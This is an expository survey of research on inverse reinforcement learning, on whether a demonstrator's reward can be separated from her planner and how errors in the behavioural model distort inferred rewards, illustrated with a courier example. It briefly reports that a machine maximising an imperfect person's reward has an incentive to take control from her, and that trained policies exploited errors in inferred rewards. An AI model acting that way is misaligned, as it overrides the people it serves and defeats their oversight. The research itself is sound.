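In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, for noisy demonstrators and rewards that are linear in known features, the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. Earlier guarantees gave a rate of 1/√n, so a tenfold improvement now takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred. The 1/n rate applies to how closely the learned policy matches the demonstrator's runs and to the squared error in the reward's weights. When transitions are deterministic and some candidate reward fits exactly, no method can estimate the weights substantially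 faster.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say it is unclear whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable when transitions are random, even in simple finite problems. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions may make better use of the data, but the objective is not convex in general, so an algorithm could get stuck at a suboptimal solution. Finding the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best policy is a convex problem, but it may need more data.

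Their upper bounds also hold when no candidate reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, but the estimate then converges to the best-fitting reward, which may not be the true one. This probably matters, since *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard behavioural models as wrong in most applications.

For example, an observer who fits the Boltzmann-rational model to the distracted, coin-tossing courier will converge on β(x − 0.9y) = 1, whatever the far job is worth to her. A faster algorithm would reach the same answer sooner. Even with unlimited computation for the inner loop, the observer would have to find out about the coin to correct the error.

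## Inferring the reward and the demonstrator's rationality together

An observer who suspects that the courier tosses a coin, or has some other flaw in her decision-making, could try to infer the flaw along with the reward instead of assuming that she chooses rationally. But the observer can't separate what she wants from how well she pursues it by watching her behaviour, however much of it they see.

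Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem with two unknowns. One is the reward function R. The other is the planner p. Like a behavioural model, it turns a reward function into a policy, but the observer has to infer it instead of choosing it. The planner contains everything about how the demonstrator pursues her goals, including her skills, biases and mistakes. A planner–reward pair is compatible with the demonstrator's policy if

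p(R) = π_D

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the demonstrator's complete policy, under which she always takes the same action in a given state. The observer can therefore already predict everything she will do and would learn nothing by watching her longer.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

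The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

Suppose the courier always takes the near job. She may value the near and far jobs at 10 and 5, or at 5 and 10, or she may want only to go home. If her planner produces "take the near job" whatever her reward is, all of these rewards fit her behavior. Someone who works entirely from habit would come close to having such a planner.

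Behaviour also rules out very few planners. Any planner that can produce the observed policy for some reward remains possible, so the courier's record excludes a planner that always takes the far job, but few others.

Assigning probabilities to planners doesn't avoid the problem. To calculate how likely a policy is under a given reward, the observer has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

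The observer cannot get P(p) from the record. Suppose the observer gives a 90 percent probability to a planner that always picks the best option and 10 percent to one that always picks the worst. If the observer also considers each reward function as likely as its negative, any record is equally likely under both planners, so the probabilities will still be 90 and 10 percent after ten years of watching the courier.

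### The cost of a wrong guess

A machine that works for the courier has to act even if it can't tell which reward is hers. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem, in which faults may have altered the reward signals a robot receives. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot can't tell whether the shower reward is false, or whether the shower is truly valuable and the reward for, say, baking cakes is false.

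Everitt and colleagues prove that, with no limits on the possible faults, every policy the robot could follow has a worst-case regret, or suboptimality, of at least half the maximum possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to IRL by treating the demonstrator's policy as a corrupted version of an optimal one.

The proof compares a reward R with its negation −R. Suppose that under R the best possible return is M, the worst is m, and the machine's policy earns J, so its regret is M − J. Under −R every return changes sign, so the best possible return is −m and the machine's regret is J − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least (M − m)/2.

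In the courier example, suppose the walk is worth nothing and x and y lie between −1 and 1. A machine that always takes the near job could lose as much as 1.9, if x = −1 and y = 1, and one that always takes the far job could lose just as much. Choosing by coin toss halves the worst-case loss to 0.95, and no other policy does better. Judged by its worst-case loss, the machine should ignore what the courier does.

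Few people would choose a machine by this standard, because it gives full weight to rewards that nobody believes she has. The bound shows how much IRL depends on an assumption about her planner, not how badly IRL will perform.

### Why simplicity does not help

An observer could choose among compatible planner–reward pairs by preferring simple ones, as scientists do when choosing among the infinitely many curves that pass through a set of data points. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They construct three degenerate pairs that are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

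| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the courier | What a machine would do to maximise this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She takes the near job but wants nothing | Anything, since all policies are equally good |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to take the near job for its own sake | Take the near job, as she does |
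| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates taking the near job, and always does what she hates most | Take the far job |

These pairs are simple because each contains little besides the policy. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three. In the other direction, a program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy once we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy, and

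K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π_D) + a ≤ K(p, R) + b

for every compatible pair (p, R), where a and b are small constants.

An observer could exclude these three pairs by hand, but a sign-flipped pair is harder to dismiss. Take the correct pair, reverse the sign of the reward, and replace the planner p by −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R). The two reversals cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π_D

Suppose the courier values the near job at 10 and the far job at 5, and picks the better option by comparing 10 with 4.5. A second courier values the jobs at −10 and −5, and picks the worse option by comparing −10 with −4.5. Both take the near job. A machine that served the second courier's reward would take the far job and leave the first courier 5.5 a day worse off. The program for the second courier's reward and decision rule is nearly the same length as the program for the first's, so choosing the simpler program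 isn't a reliable way to tell a reward from its negative.

### More environments do not help either

If the courier is optimal, an observer can remove most of the ambiguity about her reward by changing her environment, as Amin and Singh did when they moved the walls of a maze. This does not work when her planner is also unknown. Maximising R and minimising −R lead to the same choices in every environment, so the courier and her double would react identically if the near job closed or the discount changed. The observer also cannot rule out the indifferent planner, because a planner can take the environment as an input and return whatever policy the observer saw there.

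The observer could offer a bonus for the far job, but the courier's response shows whether she picks the better option only if the observer assumes that she likes money. Under that assumption, switching to the far job would suggest that she does, since a person who picks the worse option would avoid a job that had just improved. Without it, she could also be a courier who dislikes money and always picks the worse option, because that courier would switch too. The assumption is very reasonable, but it is about her reward, and the observer did not infer it from her choices.

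Asking the demonstrator runs into the same difficulty, because her answer is another action, and interpreting it requires a model of how her answers depend on what she wants.

### Other ways to measure simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform basic operations such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign. How to define a reasonable language is an open problem. Still, the exception is little help to an observer, because designing a language that favours the correct pair would require already knowing that pair.

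Running time might also matter, since a brain has to make decisions quickly. The greedy planner seems slow because it checks the reward of every action, and each check runs the whole policy. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add running time, or its logarithm, to program length. The indifferent pair does just as well under both, since it runs the policy once and ignores the reward. The greedy pair also does well if the planner can read the reward's source code, because it can then detect that the reward was built from a policy and run that policy directly.

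Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has one of the simplest planners. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs, but a mixture that uses the indifferent solution in some states and the greedy solution in the others could still meet that requirement.

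### Could the correct pair be the simplest?

The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Occam's razor selects them over the correct pair only if the correct pair is noticeably more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and support this with informal arguments.

One argument is that the correct pair has to contain a great deal of information about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct pair would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements of rationality vary, even within one person. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds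 after hearing an argument for the other side. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected in 2019 that these arguments show that the correct pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the simplest way to generate the behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and perhaps the shortest program for it stores a person's goals and biases and calculates what she will do. Every degenerate pair would then contain the correct pair inside its copy of the policy and be slightly longer. A search that tried the shortest programs first would therefore reach the correct pair before any degenerate one.

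Kokotajlo also argued that the original reasoning proves too much. One could explain everything that has ever happened with an empty initial state and a law of nature that lists every event. Such a theory is degenerate in the same way, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

Armstrong replied that the correct pair determines how far each action falls short of the best one, which the policy alone does not. The pair therefore needs a longer program, unless the biases can be calculated from the behaviour in some simple way. Nobody has found such a way, but this is fairly weak evidence against Kokotajlo's hypothesis, because nobody has found the shortest program for human behaviour either.

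Kokotajlo is right that the argument has a gap, but his hypothesis, even if true, would do little to rule out the sign-flipped pair. "Pick the larger of 10 and 4.5" and "pick the smaller of −10 and −4.5" need about the same amount of code. If the correct version happened to be three bits shorter, the usual simplicity prior would favour it by 2³, or 8 to 1, and observing more behaviour would not improve those odds. The comparison with physics also fails here, because two theories that agree about every possible experiment are equally useful for prediction, whereas a machine that maximises the flipped reward does the opposite of what the person wants.

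Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor would fail, partly for another reason. The simplest account of a brain may have many components, none of them clearly a planner or a reward. People would then have to argue about which components a machine should respect and which it should try to improve on.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about the reward or the planner, meaning assumptions that no observation can supply. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. The comparison isn't exact, since what a courier wants is arguably a fact about her. It fits better when the observer has to decide which of her tendencies count as goals and which as mistakes, because that decision determines what a machine ought to do for her.

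*Preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction. We can treat someone as having beliefs and goals in order to predict her, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, or in order to find out what would satisfy her. The compatible pairs of reward and rationality all predict her equally well, but we have to choose among them to find out what would satisfy her.

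Rohin Shah, who has worked on learning human biases, gave an example in an interview with Filan (2020). Someone wears a seatbelt but eats a lot of cake. If she is acting optimally, she objects to dying in a crash but not to dying from her diet. If she is short-sighted, she may care about her health in general but give in to temptation. An observer can always keep assuming that she acts optimally by adding detail to the reward. Filan replied with a third interpretation, that a person can value a long life and still think some cake is worth it.

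People constantly judge what others want and how rationally they pursue it, and they often agree. If the courier walks to the far site on a public holiday and finds it locked, people conclude that she made a mistake, not that she wanted to find it locked. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, because their theorem applies to human observers too. They hope that a small set of these assumptions would be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data.

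One possibility is to look at how a person makes decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only four tens would beat it, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, we could see from its code whether it estimated its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when those chances were high or low. This helps only if a variable labelled as the probability of winning represents that probability. For a human Alice, we would have to work out what her brain activity represents.

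The choice of pair also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose a delivery app sends the courier alarming messages until she starts taking the far job. In one compatible pair, she is rational and now wants the far job, while in another she still prefers the near job and the messages have overridden her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where her behaviour has high regret under her own reward. They warn that a machine which maximises an imperfect person's reward has an incentive to take control from her, because her mistakes reduce that reward.

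### Learning biases from simulated demonstrators

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much an observer has to assume in practice. They first assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This excludes planners that change arbitrarily between environments, but not the sign flip. They therefore also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer knows her reward in some of the tasks.

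The tasks were random 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. One simulated demonstrator planned optimally and five had biases:

- Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards. The naive one didn't foresee this and stopped at small rewards on the way to larger ones, while the sophisticated one took detours to avoid temptation.
- One planned only a short distance ahead.
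- One was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities.

The learned planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate repeated Bellman updates. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Gradient descent can adjust either the network's weights or the rewards until the output matches the demonstrator's policy.

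When some rewards were known, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 policies and their rewards, then froze it and inferred the rewards behind 1,000 other policies. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies, so that it started as a nearly optimal planner. They then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the biased demonstrator.

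To score an inferred reward, they computed the best policy for it and measured how much true reward that policy collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The averages over their demonstrators are:

| Method | All 12 demonstrators | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally, then fixed | 67 | 87 | 47 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational, then fixed | 80 | 75 | 85 |
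| Network learned from known rewards | 90 | 87 | 92 |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 86 | 87 | 86 |
| Network learned from a random start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact optimal planner, no network | 72 | 96 | 48 |

Learning the planner did better on average than fixing it in advance, but only with a further assumption. When the planner started from a random state, the inferred rewards were nearly useless, yet this version predicted behaviour best. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 percent for the version with a near-optimal start. Its planner and reward worked well together, but the reward could not be interpreted without that planner.

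Approximating the planner with a network also introduced errors. For the demonstrators without noise, an exact planner that assumed optimality scored 96, although five of the six were biased, while the learned networks scored 87. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is, which is enough to do well in these grids. They conclude that the approximation error outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. This is true of the demonstrators without noise, but the exact planner did far worse than the learned networks on the noisy ones. An exact planner that allowed for noise would have been a fairer comparison.

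Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than a near-optimal start, and was surprised that the difference was small. He also said the network learned to plan well only after he added an extra layer. Starting from an optimal planner was the first way he thought of to impose near-optimality. Filan pointed out that the strength of this assumption then depends on details such as the step size and the length of training. The method therefore assumes that the demonstrator is near-optimal without stating a bound on ε.

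The assumption that she plans the same way everywhere is also stronger than it looks. Shah and colleagues accept it for variations of one task, but expect people's biases to differ between tasks. Their experiments used no human demonstrators. By the time of the interview, Shah was fairly confident that learning a reward from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work, and he preferred systems that keep checking with people about what they want.

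### Training on behaviour with known rewards

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, drop the planner. They collect behaviour from many tasks with known rewards and train a neural network to infer the reward directly from the behaviour. On the grids from the 2019 study, for every type of demonstrator, their method came close to the maximum score and did at least as well as the earlier method with known rewards.

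They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one set of demonstrations, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its goal, like the courier's double, who does the opposite of what her reward recommends. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.93, where 1 means being at the goal throughout and 0 means getting no closer than the start. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.96, and standard imitation methods scored below zero. In another test, the arm only gestured towards the place where an object should go. A policy trained on the rewards the network inferred could pick up the object and move it there, scoring 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true reward.

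Known rewards can therefore resolve even a reversal, because the training data show how behaviour relates to goals. The method needs a lot of such data for hard tasks. When the demonstrations circled the wrong point, it scored 0.78 at moving objects with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states in each, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each. Some failures occurred because policies exploited errors in the inferred reward in states that the labelled data did not cover.

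Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the probability-weighted average of the rewards consistent with the behaviour. The proof assumes that the new demonstrator's behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data. A network trained on couriers who pick the better job could not identify a courier who picks the worse job.

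In these experiments, the simulator supplied the rewards. With people, someone has to make a normative assumption about what they were trying to do in the training tasks. Filan suggested making that assumption more plausible by paying people in lottery tickets, as some economics experiments do. If people want to win and maximise expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to them as one, even when twice the money would not be worth twice as much. An observer could use such tasks to learn how a courier plans, but would still have to assume that she plans her working day in the same way.

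### Learning less about the planner

Other researchers avoid learning a complete planner. The simplest option keeps the Boltzmann-rational model and fits only its constant β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) reports that fitting β to human data, separately for each type of feedback, improved reward learning even when people had systematic biases. It also reports that overestimating people's rationality could make reward learning much worse.

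*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate rationality constant for each feature of a task. A robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations, then asks for more in which the person attends to particular features. The designers set rationality high for those features and low for the rest. This assumes that people do as they are asked, which seems sensible, although the demonstrations alone could not establish it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) instead estimates biases that come from what people pay attention to.

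A demonstrator might also start out incompetent and improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning her average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero over time. As with an optimal demonstrator, her behaviour reveals which action she prefers in each state, but generally not how she ranks the others. Stronger results are possible if she follows the Boltzmann-rational model while she learns, but following it exactly requires perfect estimates of the value of every action, which she is unlikely to have while still learning.

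## How much error in the model of the demonstrator is tolerable

An observer who can't learn how a demonstrator plans has to assume a model of it, and with human demonstrators that model will always be slightly wrong. IRL can improve as psychology improves if a roughly correct model of behaviour gives a roughly correct reward. But a better model may be no safer than a crude one if a small error in it can reverse the reward.

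More data does not remove this kind of error, as the example of the coin-tossing courier showed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes it from the statistical error that arises when an algorithm's functions are too simple to represent the demonstrator's policy.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing two rewards number by number is misleading. Doubling every reward changes all the numbers and none of the choices, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same job are almost equal and recommend opposite things. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use the STARC distance, which compares rewards by how they rank policies. To calculate it:

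1. Among all the rewards that differ from R by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares. Call it c(R).
2. Divide c(R) by its length ‖c(R)‖, the square root of that sum, to get s(R). If c(R) is zero, leave it as it is.
3. Take half the distance between the results:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. A reward that ranks some policies above others is at a distance of 0.5 from one that ranks all policies equally. Skalse and Abate also give 0.5 as the approximate distance between unrelated rewards, but their formula gives 0.71 for vectors at right angles.

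Suppose the courier has three options, each of which ends her day in one step, so subtracting the average reward removes the shaping. If the near job, the far job and going home are worth 10, 9.9 and 0 under one reward and 10, 0 and 9 under another, the distance between the two rewards is 0.84, although the near job is the best option under both.

*STARC* (2023) proves that this distance limits how much harm a wrong reward can do. If a machine moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good under R₂, its loss under the true reward R₁ satisfies

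J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant and the maximum and minimum are over all policies. There is also a lower bound of the same form for the worst such move, so a large distance always means that some apparent improvement would do real damage. The bounds measure damage relative to the most that any choice of policy could gain or lose.

### Errors that do little harm

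Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and g the one that the demonstrator follows. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g, within a tolerance h, if the distance d(R₁, R₂) is at most h whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂). Any reward the observer could infer from the demonstrator's policy is then within h of her true reward, R₂. They also require that f identifies the reward to within h when f is correct, that f can account for every policy g produces, and that f and g differ.

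For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, they prove that f is robust to g exactly when the demonstrator always behaves as f predicts for some reward within h of her own. Villin and colleagues use a similar idea to extend their work on transfer. If a reward close to the expert's own explains her behaviour, a policy trained on the learned reward performs as well in a new environment as she would, apart from the usual estimation error.

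A wrong value of β is harmless by this standard, because it changes the scale of the inferred reward but not the ranking of policies. This holds only if the rest of the model is correct, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that overestimating the rationality of biased people can make reward learning much worse.

Other mistakes are harmless if the observer only needs the best policy in the same environment. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the Boltzmann-rational model finds the optimal policies whenever the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The distracted, coin-tossing courier meets this condition. But if her three options are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, she takes the far job as often as she goes home, so the observer infers that they are worth the same. The inferred reward is a distance of 0.50 from the true one, and it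 would not show which of these two options is better if the near job closed.

The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification when h is small, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. This is due more to ambiguity than to misspecification, since optimal behaviour doesn't determine the ranking of policies even when the model is correct. Requiring only that the observer find the best policy doesn't help, because when a demonstrator departs from the model by taking different actions, the observer infers that those actions are the best ones.

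### Nearly identical behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that a model whose predictions are always close to the demonstrator's policy is guaranteed to lead to a reward close to hers only if rewards that are far apart always produce noticeably different policies. No continuous behavioural model, including both of the standard noisy models, has this property for any reward tolerance below 1, however small a policy difference counts as noticeable.

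The proof uses a reward R and its opposite −R. Multiplying both by a very small number leaves the distance between them at 1 but makes the agent almost indifferent under either, so the two policies are almost the same. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because an agent can also be almost indifferent between two large rewards. Suppose the courier chooses between two jobs with β = 1. If the first is worth 10.05 and the second 10, she takes the first on 51.2 percent of days. If the values are swapped, she takes it on 48.8 percent. It would take about 6,400 days of records for either figure to be two standard errors from an even split.

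That example is not very worrying, because the courier would lose only 0.05 a day if a machine chose the wrong job. The distance is large because it measures loss relative to the amount at stake, which is almost nothing here. A more serious case has three options worth 20, 0 and 10 under one reward and 20, 10 and 0 under another. Under both rewards, the courier takes the first option on all but about one day in 22,000, so a tiny error in the model of her mistakes could hide the difference between the rewards. If the first option then disappeared, she would lose 10 a day if a machine chose for her using the wrong reward.

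### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

Skalse and Abate also prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. This holds for every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including all three standard ones, in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

In their example, as with the courier's original two jobs, an agent can go straight to the end or pass through another state on the way. Suppose the near job is worth 10, the walk 0 and the far job 10, and the courier's discount factor is 0.89. The far route is then worth 8.9 to her. An observer who assumes her discount factor is 0.9 looks for rewards that make the far route worth 8.9 at 0.9. One candidate values the walk at 188.9 and the far job at −200, since 188.9 − 180 = 8.9. At her real discount factor, the same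 rewards make the far route worth 188.9 − 178 = 10.9, which is more than the near job's 10, so maximizing them leads to the wrong job.

Larger bonuses, positive or negative, produce larger distortions, until they outweigh everything else in the reward. Two possible demonstrators can then have almost opposite rewards and still behave identically. The observer has to infer the same reward for both, and the only one within about 0.5 of each true reward is complete indifference.

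Errors about the transition probabilities have the same effect through S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap around. The demonstrator believes the floor is slippery, so that a move to the right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for all three outcomes, and another −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 for a move to the right, so the demonstrator behaves the same way under either. But if the observer assumes that moves never slip, the first reward favours going right, while the second, whose signs are reversed for moves to the left, favours going left.

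These are worst-case results, and a single strange reward can make a model fail the test. The courier's observer could reject a walk worth 188.9 as absurd. If she knew that the walk was worth nothing, the only remaining answer would be that the far job is worth 8.9/0.9, or 9.89, which is almost right. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, and suggest asking instead whether the error is small for most of the rewards a demonstrator is likely to have. They add that a restriction is safe only if it doesn't exclude the true reward. Assuming that the walk is worth nothing would exclude the true reward if the courier loved walking.

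### When the error grows in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They measure error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the demonstrator's and grows as they move further apart. They represent the reward as a list of parameters θ and measure its error by squared distance.

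Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result. When actions are continuous, for any recorded data and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose policy is almost the same as the model's, who is most likely to take exactly the recorded actions, and whose reward is very far from the inferred one. Suppose a courier can leave home at any moment, and an observer infers from four departure times that she likes to start early. She could instead like to start late but have narrow spikes in her probability of leaving at exactly those four moments. The spikes would barely change her overall behaviour, but they would make her true reward the best explanation of the record. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator contrived, which seems right.

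For less contrived demonstrators, they prove that

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter list and θ* is the true one. The average on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving the error in the behavioural model therefore halves the bound. The theorem requires strong log-concavity: for every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability, as a function of θ, must curve downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better.

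Skalse and Abate object that the log-concavity condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether to expect it in practice. They also object to assuming that a single reward fits the data best and to measuring error by squared distance. Hong and colleagues do give an intuition for the condition and a simple navigation problem that violates it. Hong and colleagues set aside ambiguity as a separate issue, but log-concavity already excludes it. If two rewards gave the same action probabilities in some state, the curvature would make every action there more probable under the reward halfway between them, and the probabilities would add up to more than one.

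The condition therefore requires that any two candidate rewards produce different behaviour in every state. It fails for the courier if both x and y are unknown, because many pairs give the same value of x − 0.9y. If only x is unknown and β = 1, it can hold, but c depends on how often she makes mistakes. The multiplier 2/c is about 19 when the difference between the jobs can't exceed 2, and about 44,000 when it can be as large as 10. So the guarantee is weakest when the demonstrator may be close to optimal.

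Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount factor, by

2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where R_max is the largest possible reward. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this comes to 3.6. A model that predicted a coin toss every time would never have a divergence above 0.69, so the bound guarantees very little in this case.

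Their experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In every case tested, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. In three small grids, a simulated demonstrator could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a more dangerous route to a goal of unknown value. Some demonstrators underestimated how often moves went wrong, and others were short-sighted. In a lunar landing game, the unknown was the position of the landing pad. Some demonstrators misjudged the effect of their engines, and others had not finished learning to fly.

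They then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers mixed this policy with a near-optimal one to produce a series of increasingly accurate models of the players, and the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is good evidence that the error need not jump suddenly as a model improves. But each experiment had only one unknown number, so the large, cancelling rewards behind Skalse and Abate's results could not arise.

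### Wrong models and irrational people

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested whether irrationality itself makes rewards hard to infer. They simulated demonstrators with different biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality, and distorting the transition probabilities gives optimism or an illusion of control. Other changes produce short-sightedness, loss aversion and a tendency to care only about the best moment of an experience.

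They tested these demonstrators in 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. When the observer knew the exact bias, every type of demonstrator except the one based on loss aversion revealed more about the reward, in at least one setting of its bias, than a perfectly rational demonstrator did. A noisy courier has the same advantage over an optimal one, but here the advantage also appeared with biases that involve no randomness.

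In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to work out which of four rewards the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward was, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but started to overtake by going off the road if they cared a lot. Watching the three-step drivers was as informative, on average, as narrowing the four rewards down to two. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

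When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, however, its inferences could be worse than its initial probabilities. In one grid, a short-sighted demonstrator went to a nearby reward because it couldn't see a larger one farther away. The observer concluded that the nearby reward was worth almost as much. Chan and colleagues scored inferences by the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A machine acting on the same beliefs might do less badly than one would expect from this score.

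An observer who knew the type of the demonstrator's bias but not its strength often did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. The observer had only 64 rewards to choose from, each with values for just three states, which may be why a roughly correct model helped despite the theorem that any error in the discount factor can be ruinous.

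Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because they would have had no independent record of real people's true rewards to score the inferences against.

### Plans that change with time

A low discount factor doesn't fully capture how short-sighted people are. Exponential discounting, which standard MDPs use, never reverses a preference merely because time has passed. Hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd) for some constant k, can. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her today, but when the thirtieth day comes she will prefer the $100.

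Hyperbolic discounting can explain why Alice put off her task for nine days, which for a while led a model that assumed she was optimal to infer that she didn't care about it. Suppose that the work has a utility of −1 for her and brings a reward of 2.5 the next day, and that k = 1. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. So every day she plans to work tomorrow, until the last day, when she works because 0.25 is better than nothing. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the optimal model's conclusions and those of a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting.

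*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds such biases into a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and the strength of discounting together. Its agents walk round a small town looking for somewhere to eat. As in the grids of Shah and colleagues, some are naive and give in to temptation at a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café, while others are sophisticated and take a longer route to avoid the shop. The program gives each place an immediate and a delayed reward, so a doughnut can be tempting now and disappointing later.

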